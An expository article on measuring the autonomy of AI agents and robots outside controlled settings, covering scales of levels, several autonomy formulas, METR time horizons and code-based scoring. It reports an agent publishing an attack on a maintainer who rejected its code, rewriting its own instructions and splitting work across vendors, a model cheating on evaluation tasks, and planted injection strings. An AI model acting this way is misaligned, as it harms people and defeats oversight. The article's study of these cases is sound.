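# Measuring the autonomy of learning systems outside controlled environments

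## What autonomy measures assume and why deployment seldom supplies it

Autonomy, in engineering, means the degree to which a system decides and acts without human direction or intervention. Engineers have tried to measure it since the 1970s, first in robots and unmanned vehicles, later in cars, and now in AI agents, which are AI systems with tools for actions such as running code or sending messages. The measurements are useful because regulators may set different rules for different levels of autonomy, as RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* points out, and because mission planners want to forecast how a machine will perform. Most of the methods were developed in design offices and on test ranges, where the evaluator knows what the system should do, knows its surroundings and can look inside it, whereas an evaluator elsewhere may know very little.

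### An agent with an unknown operator

In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it, and the account responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh tried to find out who or what had written the post. Willison (2026), in a short note under the same title, thought the account was an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents, partly because its profile displayed crab and lobster emoji. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called it only an "alleged AI agent".

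Shambaugh had little to go on besides the account's public activity. He plotted the timestamps and found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. He used the timestamps as a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for an unobservable one. They are decent evidence that a program was running, because a person would have needed to sleep. They are much weaker evidence of who wanted the post written, because an operator could have sent an instruction at any point in those 59 hours without changing the public record. Shambaugh thought the pattern was good evidence of autonomous operation, but he left open whether the operator had directed the attack.

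Six days after the post, the operator came forward anonymously with an account that Shambaugh reproduces in a later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator said the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so that no one company saw everything it did. The operator also claimed to have sent mostly replies of five to ten words, and not to have ordered the post or read it beforehand. Along with this account came the agent's "soul" document, a file of plain-English instructions that the agent itself could rewrite. One instruction was not to stand down when it was right, and the operator did not know when that line had been added.

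Nobody outside can check any of this. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the GitHub activity, and he even compared apostrophes (curly in the operator's statement, straight in the agent's posts) to judge whether the same person had typed both. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or review, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The 75% covers two different possibilities, that the operator wrote a combative set of instructions or that the agent drifted into them by editing its own file. These odds are a careful judgement by the person the post attacked, and there is no independent ground truth to check them against. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), said more bluntly that nobody knows the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

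### Capable, granted and exercised autonomy

Autonomy is hard to measure partly because the word covers several things. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. On the first run, she sets it to request her approval for every file edit and command. On the second, she turns approvals off and leaves.

The agent is the same program both times, so its *capable autonomy*, what it could do without human help if allowed, has not changed. Its *granted autonomy*, what its permissions, settings and users let it do without asking, has gone from almost nothing to almost everything. The settings alone do not determine its *exercised autonomy*, what it actually did without human involvement in that deployment. With approvals off, the agent might finish the repair alone in forty steps, or it might stop after three and wait for an answer.

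*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. This is close to the distinction between capable and granted autonomy. NASA's early Mars rovers could act autonomously, but that capability went partly unused because failure would have been so costly that a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. The paper calls this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its competence warrants.

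The Rathbun operator's standing reply to the agent's questions was "you respond, dont ask me", which is evidence that the operator granted the agent very wide autonomy. Shambaugh's question was about how much autonomy the agent exercised in one act. Granting wide autonomy makes independent action more likely but doesn't prove it, since an operator who lets an agent do anything can still dictate a particular post.

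### Scales of levels

Engineers usually report autonomy as a level on an ordered scale that runs from full human control to none. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978, and *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) treats it as the foundation of the fine-grained scales that followed. For cars, the usual scale comes from SAE, an engineering standards body. IFTF's *Who's in Control?* lists six SAE levels, starting at Level 0, where the human does all the driving.

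*What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) offers a shorter scale based on user intervention. At level 1 the system only supplies information, and at level 2 it recommends actions that the user carries out. At level 3 it acts but needs confirmation for every action, as in the developer's first run. At level 4 the user supervises and can step in. At level 5 the user only specifies the task, as in the second run once the developer has left the room. The levels describe an arrangement between user and system, so they fit granted autonomy best.

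A more elaborate scheme came out of workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held with government agencies and their contractors. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) has three axes:

- mission complexity, which rises with time limits, demands for precision and the need to coordinate with others;
- environmental complexity, which covers terrain, weather, moving objects and radio interference, among much else;
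- human independence, with metrics such as the share of a mission that the machine's own processors plan and execute.

Each axis score is a weighted average of individual metrics. The level of autonomy itself refers only to human independence, and the other two axes provide context. NIST illustrates the need for context with a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle without human interaction but which nobody would call highly autonomous. An evaluator could average the three axis scores into one index, but NIST thought the result would probably be oversimplified.

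Bradshaw and colleagues reject levels of autonomy as a scientific basis for building such machines. Drawing on a report by the US Defense Science Board, they argue that a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and that each can divide the work between human and computer differently. A single level for the whole vehicle therefore doesn't describe any of these functions. They add that levels are not consistently ordinal, because a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation, which can make it unclear which of two actions is "higher". A single level also fails to describe the coding agent when the developer lets it edit files freely but makes it ask before publishing anything.

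The objection seems right about using a single number to describe a whole system's autonomy. It is weaker against a narrower statement, such as that a system needed human help twice on a certain task in a certain setting. But to make such a statement, an evaluator must know the task, the setting and what counted as help. These are preconditions, meaning things an evaluator must know or control before computing or interpreting a measure.

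### A known goal

NIST defines autonomy as an unmanned system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act "to achieve its goals as assigned". Molina defines it relative to a task *T*. An agent is autonomous with respect to *T* if it can translate the request for *T*, without user intervention, into a sequence of actions ⟨*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₖ⟩ that successfully fulfils the request. Without *T*, neither success nor deviation can be defined. The same Rathbun post might have been a departure from an order to fix bugs, a fairly literal application of the line about not standing down, or obedience to a direct command to retaliate, and the autonomy involved would differ in each case.

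Users in deployment often give agents goals too loose for measuring autonomy. The operator's main instruction was to find and fix bugs in science-related open source projects. It named no project, stopping point or test of success. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, attributes this looseness to a shift in who does the planning. People using a conventional control system assess the situation and break their aims down into commands. An autonomous system does this itself, so its designers face an open set of goals that they can hardly bound in advance.

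Goals also conflict and change. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, imagine a factory vehicle that runs into a safety problem during a critical, expensive delivery and has to weigh safety against completing the delivery. They expect such systems to adjust their goals over time through learning and reasoning. Even a single goal is hard to specify. An employer who replaces a cleaner with a robot could specify how it should sweep, which kinds of dirt it should remove, or how the floor should look afterwards. Someone who sees the robot leave a corner dusty cannot tell whether it failed or followed its specification.

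### A bounded environment

An environment is bounded when the evaluator knows its possible states, actions and outside influences in advance. In Pinto's description of conventional control systems, constraints on physical variables bound the environment, and human input arrives as a finite set of well-defined commands. An evaluator can count every human contribution to such a system because each one is a command on a known list.

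Boundaries also make results comparable. If one car completes a trip on a clear highway without driver intervention and another does so in a crowded city centre, both score zero interventions, but Molina notes that handling more diverse conditions is a higher degree of autonomy. Engineers of driverless vehicles therefore state an operational design domain, the constraints of place, weather, traffic and so on within which the system should work correctly.

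Such a domain restricts the driving conditions but does not list everything that can happen within them. Harel and colleagues mention cyclists who weave between road and pavement, police officers who give instructions by voice or gesture, badly marked diversions, and accidents that emergency services have not yet reached, any of which can coincide. Some people will also deliberately try to make the system behave badly. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, divides the events that change an agent's state into controllable actions, which the agent chooses, and uncontrollable actions, which the environment performs. In chess, the uncontrollable actions are the opponent's legal moves. No one has a complete list of them for a public road, so an evaluator who wants to credit the agent only with its own choices does not know all the environmental effects to subtract.

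The open internet is harder still, because much of what a language-model agent reads there can act on it as an instruction. The Rathbun agent's operator said that it had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and taken in what it read. A reader commented under Shambaugh's post that, after the attack became news, people filled the agent's blog and code pages with strings meant to make models refuse to work and with many attempts to plant commands. Any of these people could have been directing the agent, and an outsider could see some of their messages but could not tell which ones it had taken up.

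### Access to the internal state

Internal state means the system's code, memory, activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it runs) or recorded reasoning. An evaluator needs access to some of it to tell the system's own decisions from someone else's, because either could often produce the same outward behaviour. Molina distinguishes the external evaluator, who can analyse observable behaviour, from the developer, who can also examine the mechanisms behind it. Both can assess performance, but only people with access to the records can determine whether a message from the operator preceded a blog post.

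The people who hold these records have reasons to withhold them. Shambaugh observes that the Rathbun operator had an incentive to play down any involvement, and the operator released a file of instructions but no logs. Each company whose models the agent used would have held at most a fragment of the record. Vendors also guard their systems for commercial reasons. Pittman is interested in military uses, where one side wants to identify and counter the other's autonomous machines, so the machines' owner is an adversary.

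Access is of limited help when it consists of the system's account of itself. Molina points to evidence that language models can produce readable step-by-step explanations that do not match their internal logic. In one comment, the Rathbun agent wrote that its operator had told it after the incident to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it much.

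### What learning adds

A thermostat's goal is a number on a dial, and anyone who opens the case can find the rule that connects the number to the heater. Learned systems have no such rule. Sifakis describes them as learning from data instead of following a design, and their behaviour emerges from the interaction of millions of parameters. An owner with every file on the machine may still be unable to locate the goal. Written instructions such as the soul document narrow the possibilities, but how a model responds to a line like "Have strong opinions" depends on its training.

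The system's behaviour can also change with new training data, a different model behind the same account, a revised instruction file or a longer memory. A measurement describes the configuration that the evaluator tested, but the Rathbun agent changed models repeatedly and could edit its own instructions. Pittman points out more generally that a system may show less or more autonomy at runtime than its designers stated, and that an observer in the field has no way to measure which.

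Harel and colleagues argue, however, that many of the difficulties would remain even if engineers programmed every system by hand instead of having it learn, because the world would still be unpredictable and goals would still conflict.

Pittman reviewed the quantitative measures then available and concluded that all of them need a close connection to a testing apparatus and rely on operational details such as goals, mission parameters and the triggers for particular behaviours. They therefore work during design or during testing and evaluation, but not on a system that an observer encounters "in the wild". Pittman then proposed a measure that compares the actions an observer sees with a reference table of human behaviour.

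The review concerned robots, vehicles and weapons more than language-model agents, and a claim that no measure exists can quickly go out of date. Anthropic has since studied the autonomy of its coding agent in daily use, but it holds the agent's logs and so is far better placed to measure autonomy than Shambaugh was. The diagnosis therefore needs testing against cases with different amounts of access, from robots whose engineers set the mission to cyberattacks in which investigators never see the agent.

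## Measures for a known system: robot formulas and task time horizons

An inspection robot in a chemical plant is about the easiest case for measuring autonomy. Its engineers wrote the route, so they know the goal. They have a plan of the building, and the robot's software logs every command from its supervisor. Pittman's review lists four formulas from between 2010 and 2021 for the autonomy of such machines, and concludes that all four need this sort of knowledge. Taking away the formulas' inputs one at a time shows that this conclusion fits some of them better than others.

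### Goals, uncertainties and component scores

The control engineer Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, makes the goal part of the definition. He calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals *G*, under a set of uncertainties *U*, if it can achieve every goal in *G* in the presence of every uncertainty in *U* without external intervention. The uncertainties can lie inside the system, like a cold engine, or outside it, like a gust of wind. The level of autonomy is

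*L* = *M*(*G*) × *M*(*U*),

where *M* stands for some measure of a set. *M*(*G*) should reflect how many goals there are and how complex and important they are, and *M*(*U*) should reflect the number, size and frequency of the uncertainties. An ordinary cruise control, for example, holds a car's speed only while the road isn't too steep. A version that sees a hill coming and changes gear early would achieve the same goal on a wider range of roads, so its *L* would be higher.

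An evaluator who can't measure the uncertainties can use the amount of outside help instead. Antsaklis assumes that the help a system needs is inversely proportional to the uncertainty it can handle, so *M*(*I*) × *M*(*U*) = 1, where *I* is the set of interventions. This gives *L* = *M*(*G*) / *M*(*I*). A smart thermostat that detects when the residents go out scores higher than a simple one because it keeps them equally comfortable with fewer adjustments. Help from another machine also counts as intervention.

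In an appendix, Antsaklis works through the six SAE driving levels. The goal at every level is to drive like a human under any normal road conditions, so *M*(*G*) is always 10. He first sets *M*(*I*) to 1/*M*(*U*), then considers intervention values that fall in roughly even steps.

| Driving level | *M*(*U*) | *L* = 10 × *M*(*U*) | *M*(*I*) in even steps | *L* = 10 / *M*(*I*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
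| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

A fully autonomous car scores 1.25 times as much as a level 4 car in one version of the formula and 20 times as much in the other. Both versions rank the cars in the same order, but Antsaklis set that order himself when he chose the inputs, so the formula seems most useful for making a ranking explicit. He thinks comparing two systems is perhaps straightforward when they have the same goals but different uncertainties, and harder when their goals also differ.

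An evaluator who doesn't know the goals can't calculate either factor, because *U* contains only the uncertainties that affect the goals. The designers of an autopilot, for instance, can ignore the interior of the passenger cabin unless it changes the aircraft's weight. Overlooking interventions is more dangerous, because the formula still produces a number. A level 3 car with *M*(*I*) = 4 scores 2.5 in the last column. If the evaluator overlooks three quarters of the help, *M*(*I*) falls to 1 and the score rises to 10, which is higher than the level 4 car's. As the recorded help approaches zero, *L* grows without limit.

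The evaluator also has to decide where the system ends. Antsaklis points out that a car and its driver together are highly autonomous because they can cope with wind and hills, whereas the car alone is less autonomous. The boundary is obvious for the inspection robot but less obvious for the Rathbun agent, which edits its own instructions and uses models from several companies.

According to Pittman's summary, *A Metrics Framework for Quantifying Autonomy in Complex Systems* (Hrabia, Masuch and Albayrak, 2015) scores a system's autonomy on six dimensions: how it decides, learns, adapts, reasons from its beliefs, plans towards its goals, and perceives and acts on its surroundings. Each dimension has its own formula, and a further function combines the normalised results into one continuous score. According to Pittman's table, the normalisation subtracts the lowest score from the raw score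 and divides the result by the highest.

If those extremes come from the group of robots under comparison, a robot's score depends on which other robots are in the group. Suppose three robots have raw scores of 4, 6 and 10 on one dimension. The middle robot gets (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. If a fourth robot with a score of 20 joins the group, the middle robot's score drops to 0.1, even though the robot hasn't changed. The framework also doesn't map its scores to any scale of levels, so 0.2 has no fixed meaning outside the group.

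This framework supports Pittman's claim better than any of the others. An evaluator can watch a robot swerve around a pallet, but would normally need its software or records to score its beliefs, its reasoning or what it has learned. The evaluator could drop those dimensions and combine the rest, but the result would be a narrower measure under the same name.

### Counting the supervisor's interactions

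Meakin (2021) proposed a measure that replaces most of these judgements with two counts. In Pittman's summary, Meakin's Behavioural Independence Level is proportional to

(environment changes − supervisor interactions) / environment changes.

An environment change is anything that alters the robot's surroundings, such as opening a door or setting down a sensor. Meakin treats initiative as a proxy for independent decision-making and maps the result onto the human-independence axis of the NIST framework. It measures exercised autonomy because it counts what happened in one deployment.

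Suppose the inspection robot's shift includes 200 environment changes and 20 supervisor interactions. The share is (200 − 20) / 200 = 0.90.

If the supervisor moves to another building and uses a channel that the evaluator can't see, the evaluator records no interactions and the share becomes (200 − 0) / 200 = 1.00, even though the robot received exactly as much help as before. Every interaction that the evaluator misses raises the share, so a perfect score could come from an independent robot or from an incomplete record of its supervisor's help.

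The count of changes also depends on how finely the evaluator divides them. One evaluator might record the opening of a door as one change, and another might record the latch and the door separately. If the second evaluator splits every change in two, the same shift has 400 changes but still 20 interactions, which gives (400 − 20) / 400 = 0.95. Splitting every change into *m* parts gives 1 − 0.10/*m*, so an evaluator can bring the share as close to 1 as they like by dividing changes more finely.

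Two robots can still be compared fairly if the same person counts for both. A second robot with 200 changes and 40 interactions scores 0.80, below the first robot's 0.90. With the finer count, the second robot scores 0.90 and the first 0.95, so the order is the same. But if one plant uses the coarse count for the first robot and another uses the finer count for the second, both score 0.90 even though the second needed twice as much help. The score is therefore hard to interpret unless the counting rule is reported with it.

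The supervisor's interactions also vary in how much they contribute. A supervisor who sends one message with a complete plan for the shift lowers the share only to 0.995, although the robot has made hardly any decisions. If a supervisor instead sends 300 small confirmations, the share falls to −0.50. A forklift driver who moves pallets raises the share if the evaluator counts those changes as well, so someone has to decide which changes the robot made.

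The formula doesn't include the robot's goal. A robot that wanders into the wrong hall and knocks over a row of gas cylinders scores very well, because it changes its environment many times without consulting anyone. Meakin's share therefore can't show whether the robot was independently doing its job. An evaluator can compute it without knowing the robot's goal or code, but needs a record of what the supervisor did.

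### Predicting a system from its own past

Two other measures estimate how far a system's own past determines what it does next. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, adapted a statistical method from economics. One series of data "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other series beyond what that series' own past allows. Yesterday's share prices, for instance, might improve a forecast of today's investment that already uses past investment. Seth instead measured how much a system's own past improves predictions of it beyond what the past of its environment allows.

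Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, write this as two regressions. The evaluator first predicts the system's variable, say the robot's speed, from past values of external variables such as slope and distance to the nearest obstacle. The errors of this prediction are *ε*. The evaluator then adds the robot's own past speeds to the predictors and gets a new set of errors, *ε*′. The robot's G-autonomy is

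*A* = ln( var(*ε*) / var(*ε*′) ).

If the robot's past doesn't improve the prediction, the two error variances are equal and *A* is zero. If it halves the error variance, *A* is ln 2, about 0.69. Seth tried the measure on a simulation of predation and found that evolutionary adaptation increased the animals' G-autonomy. That is a reasonable check, but the person who writes a simulation has access to every variable in it.

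The evaluator needs only time series for this calculation, not a goal, test apparatus or source code. This appears to be a counterexample to Pittman's claim, but it depends on having all the relevant series.

Suppose a remote operator sets the inspection robot's speed every second with a joystick. The operator's hand moves slowly, so successive commands have a correlation of 0.9. The commands have a variance of 1, and random wheel slip, independent each second, adds 0.1 to the variance of the robot's speed. An evaluator with the joystick data can predict the speed except for the slip. The robot's past speeds don't improve that prediction, so the error variance is 0.1 with or without them and *A* = ln(0.1/0.1) = 0, which is right for a machine under remote control.

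Without the joystick data, and with no other external influence on speed, the first regression leaves an error variance of 1.1. Adding the robot's previous speed, which now carries information about the operator's previous command, reduces the variance to about 0.36, so *A* is about 1.1. The evaluator has therefore recorded the steadiness of the operator's commands as the robot's autonomy.

Barrett and colleagues describe a partial correction for unmeasured influences. It adds the present values of the other measured variables to the regressions, so that these can absorb some of the hidden influence. The correction works only if the hidden influence affects all the variables to roughly the same degree. A plant-wide voltage drop might meet this condition, but a private command to one robot would not, because it changes the robot's speed without affecting the slope of the floor.

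The result also depends on which variables the evaluator includes in the system. Barrett and colleagues imagine adding an exact duplicate of an element that is autonomous with respect to its background. Each copy predicts the other perfectly, so neither appears autonomous if the evaluator treats the other as part of the environment. They therefore treat the pair as one system with several variables, and replace each variance with the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the errors occupy. The pair then appears jointly autonomous. To apply this method to two accounts outside a controlled environment, an evaluator would first have to know that they were part of the same system.

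The sampling interval affects G-autonomy much as the counting rule affects Meakin's measure. If a robot has no external influences and its speed each second depends only on its speed the second before, with a correlation of 0.9, its G-autonomy is ln(1 / (1 − 0.81)), or about 1.66. If the evaluator records the same robot's speed only every two seconds, the correlation falls to 0.81 and the G-autonomy to about 1.07.

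A high value may also have little to do with decisions. A cart coasting across a smooth floor would have high G-autonomy because its speed is very predictable from one moment to the next. A robot that chose the best response to every obstacle would have none if its responses depended only on recorded features of its surroundings. Seth's measure captures self-determination in a statistical sense, which differs from acting without human direction. Human direction enters the calculation only if the evaluator has recorded it as an external variable.

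Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, had already made what they called a tentative proposal along similar lines. Their measure uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols it is *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁ ; *S*ₙ | *E*), the mutual information between consecutive states *S* of the system, given the history *E* of its environment. A device that switches between two equally likely states might illustrate it:

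- If the environment dictates each state, the previous state adds nothing and the measure is 0 bits.
- If the device follows a fixed alternating pattern of its own, from an unknown starting point, the previous state settles the next one and the measure is 1 bit.
- If the device flips a coin each time, the measure is 0 bits again, although nothing outside controls it.

Seth's measure is closely related to this one. Barrett and colleagues show that, for data with a Gaussian distribution, Granger causality is exactly twice the corresponding information measure. By the same algebra, G-autonomy is twice the conditional mutual information for such data, as long as both use the same stretch of the past and natural logarithms. The information measure can also detect relationships that a linear regression would miss.

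The measure requires the evaluator to know how the system and its environment affect each other. It works well when the system can't influence the environment. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, in an earlier working paper, say that when a system has full control over its environment, the evaluator should ignore the environment instead. Suppose a robot chalks arrows on the floor and later follows them. The arrows are part of the environment's history, so an evaluator who conditions on that history attributes the robot's earlier decisions to the environment. Most working robots control part of their surroundings and respond to the rest. An AI agent that keeps notes in files presents the same ambiguity, because the notes are its memory but other people may be able to edit them.

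Pittman's claim is therefore too broad. It holds for Antsaklis's formula, which is meaningless without goals, and probably for Hrabia's framework. Meakin's and Seth's measures can be used without a goal or the system's code, but both greatly overstate autonomy when someone directs the system unseen. So in the Rathbun case, even a much longer series of timestamps would not have been enough without the operator's messages.

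### Time horizons on fixed tasks

Speed and slope are convenient time series, but an AI agent's work is largely text and code, so evaluators usually control the inputs. They measure capable autonomy by writing the tasks, running the agent on their own machines without human help, and keeping a transcript of each run.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses the result as a time horizon. It first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person. An agent then attempts the tasks, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Agents generally succeed more often on tasks that are short for humans, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

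*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs and *β* is the steepness of the curve. The fitted value *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *h* is 8 hours and *β* is 0.6, the curve predicts success on about 86% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 14% of 64-hour tasks.

The hours in a time horizon are the time a human would need for the task, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes. The horizon also differs from how long an agent runs in real use, which Anthropic has measured from its own logs.

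METR works under conditions similar to those of the inspection robot's engineers. It knows the tasks, limits the environment and has the transcripts. Even so, in June 2026 METR reported three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depending on how it treated cheating. The horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

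Cheating here means getting a passing score in a way the task's author didn't intend, such as finding the expected answers. How the evaluator counts cheating can change the success rate considerably. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent attempts ten long tasks. It cheats on four, and of the other six it solves three and fails three. Its success rate is 30% (3 out of 10) if cheating counts as failure, 50% (3 out of 6) if the evaluator discards the four runs, and 70% (7 out of 10) if cheating counts as success.

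Because the scale is logarithmic, raising the success rate at a given task length from 30% to 70%, with the same steepness of 0.6, multiplies the horizon by about seven.

The agent's behaviour is the same in all three calculations, but the evaluator judges it against different goals. An evaluator who counts a cheating run as a success assumes that the goal was to get a pass from the scorer, while one who counts it as a failure assumes that the goal was to do the work as the author intended. Discarding the run avoids the choice by treating the attempt as no evidence either way. METR wrote the tasks, but a written task can still leave open which methods are acceptable, and when an agent finds such a gap, the evaluator has to decide afterwards whether its method was acceptable.

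For someone who wants to delegate work, 11.3 hours is probably the most useful of the three values, because a cheated solution usually leaves the work undone. It may understate what the model could do, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. The 71-hour value rests on the assumption that the model would have done as well on the discarded tasks as on others of the same length. If the model tends to cheat when it gets stuck, that value is too high. Both higher values also depend heavily on extending the curve beyond the data, because few of METR's tasks are anywhere near that long.

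All three calculations also require someone to identify the cheating. An evaluator who saw only the final scores would count every cheating run as a success and report the highest number. Access to the transcripts therefore affects the result even on a test with fixed tasks, and any cheating the reviewers overlook raises the horizon.

### Autonomy as a threshold of task complexity

Human completion time is a debatable measure of difficulty. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) object in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* that it mixes the demands of a task with differences in human ability. An accountant and a programmer, for example, would take very different times over the same spreadsheet. Wang and colleagues consider counting the agent's raw actions no better, because the count depends on how the agent operates. One agent may need ten clicks where another types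 a single command.

They count steps in a workflow instead. Their procedure takes the record of an agent's actions and groups it into a hierarchy of steps with recognisable purposes. Editing the layout of a set of slides, for example, might contain the smaller step of adjusting the title fonts. The complexity *k* of a piece of work is the number of smallest steps inside it. For each level of complexity they calculate the success rate *SR*(*k*), the fraction of tasks at that level that the agent completed. Autonomy is then

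max { *k* | *SR*(*k*) ≥ *H* },

the highest complexity at which the agent's success rate reaches a chosen threshold *H*.

The threshold can help a user decide what to delegate. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants 80% reliability on implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm, which agents don't reach on the whole task. They recommend splitting the task into simpler pieces and delegating those. METR's 50% horizon is similar, with *H* set at one half, but METR reads the crossing point off a fitted curve, while Wang and colleagues look at each level separately.

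Assessing each level separately can produce odd results. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks at level 1, 85% at level 2, 70% at level 3 and 82% at level 4. With *H* at 80%, its autonomy is 4, although it falls below the threshold at level 3. This could happen in practice because Wang and colleagues found that agents had trouble retrieving information and coordinating with others, particularly on the simpler tasks. They ask for statistical confidence that the success rate is above the threshold, which should at least exclude levels that an agent passed by luck on a few tasks.

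The evidence for the complexity scale is decent but not overwhelming. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of tasks at adjacent levels, and it judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of the comparisons. The scale counts only steps, so a task with twenty routine steps could rank above one with five difficult steps. It leaves out how strongly the steps depend on each other and how much the environment changes during the task, because those are hard to estimate from a task description.

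The method also needs the agent's action records, since the workflow comes from them. An agent that takes an illegitimate shortcut would probably produce a shorter workflow, so cheating might change the task's measured complexity as well as its outcome. Someone still has to decide, as METR did, whether the shortcut counts as a success.

A low score can also reflect a shortage of hard tasks. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks that Wang and colleagues found had a complexity of 6 or less, so agents working outside those fields had little opportunity to show that they could handle harder ones. In fields that did have complex tasks, such as software engineering, success rates fell sharply as complexity rose.

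Wang and colleagues studied 43 collections of test tasks, which cover the economy very unevenly. They estimate that management work is 88% digital, but it accounts for only 1.4% of the test examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%. They think the builders of these tests have favoured fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check, and they list ambiguous objectives among the difficulties of management and legal work. An agent's threshold therefore comes mostly from tasks whose goals someone could state clearly in advance. It is weaker evidence about a loose assignment, such as the Rathbun operator's instruction to find and fix bugs, where the agent also has to work out what the task is.

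## Reading an agent's code and recording its user's involvement

An agent with a loose assignment has no fixed set of tasks for an evaluator to score. But its developer may share the source code, or its user may agree to record how often the agent needed help. Two groups of researchers proposed measures of these kinds in 2025. The code mostly shows how much autonomy the developer granted, while the user's record shows how much involvement the agent requested, and the two can differ widely for the same agent.

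### Scoring an agent without running it

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) wanted to assess agents without running them, because an agent that can execute code may do damage during the evaluation and a realistic test environment is expensive. Reading the code is cheaper and can begin before deployment, and evaluators could apply the same criteria to many agents.

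An agent consists of a language model and ordinary software, often called orchestration code, which passes the model's output to tools and determines when a human can give input. Cihon and colleagues examine this code to assess *impact*, which is what the agent can do and where, and *oversight*, which is how developers and users can monitor and direct it. They divide these into five attributes with three levels each.

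| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Preconfigured tools for specific actions | Any action that code can perform |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that keeps the agent from directly changing the machine it runs on | Access to the internet and the local machine |
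| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible sequence with a limit on its length | No limit |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Agent always consults the user | Agent consults the user about when to stop | Agent never consults the user |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The last attribute fits awkwardly because deleting an agent's logs doesn't make it more independent, although a user who can't see what the agent is doing is less likely to step in. Cihon and colleagues leave out how specific the agent's goals are and what it does after a failure, because these depend on the model or the deployment. An evaluator can therefore fill in the table without knowing the agent's goal.

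### Ten applications built with AutoGen

Cihon and colleagues tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents and groups of agents that talk to each other. Three researchers scored ten applications, five of which they picked for their popularity on GitHub and five for their significance. They looked for particular settings:

1. For actions, they checked whether the developer had switched code execution off. An application with code execution off scored lower, or middle if its instructions told it to execute specific functions. Any other application scored higher.
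2. For environment, they checked for Docker, a program that runs software in a container. Docker without a configured browser scored lower, Docker with a browser scored middle, and no Docker scored higher.
3. For orchestration, they looked for a maximum number of rounds or automatic replies. A maximum of one scored lower, a larger maximum scored middle, and no maximum scored higher.
4. For the human in the loop, they read a setting called `human_input_mode`. "Always" scored lower, "terminate" or a mixture scored middle, and "never" scored higher.
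5. For observability, they searched the code for logs and displays.

The first and third rules give the highest score when a line of code is missing, so the score depends on both the framework's defaults and the developer's choices. Most of the developers had kept AutoGen's defaults, but Composio's developers consistently ran code outside the protected container.

The researchers discussed their scores and agreed on the following results. Fleiss' kappa measures how much the raters agreed beyond chance, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

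| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which is decent for a pilot. Agreement was lowest on actions, partly because a reader who looks only for AutoGen's settings may miss tools that developers have added themselves or a second framework they have used.

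The separate scores are more informative than a single level. GPT-Academic, for example, can run arbitrary code in an unconstrained environment with no limit on rounds, but it always consults its user, while Composio follows a fixed sequence and never consults anyone.

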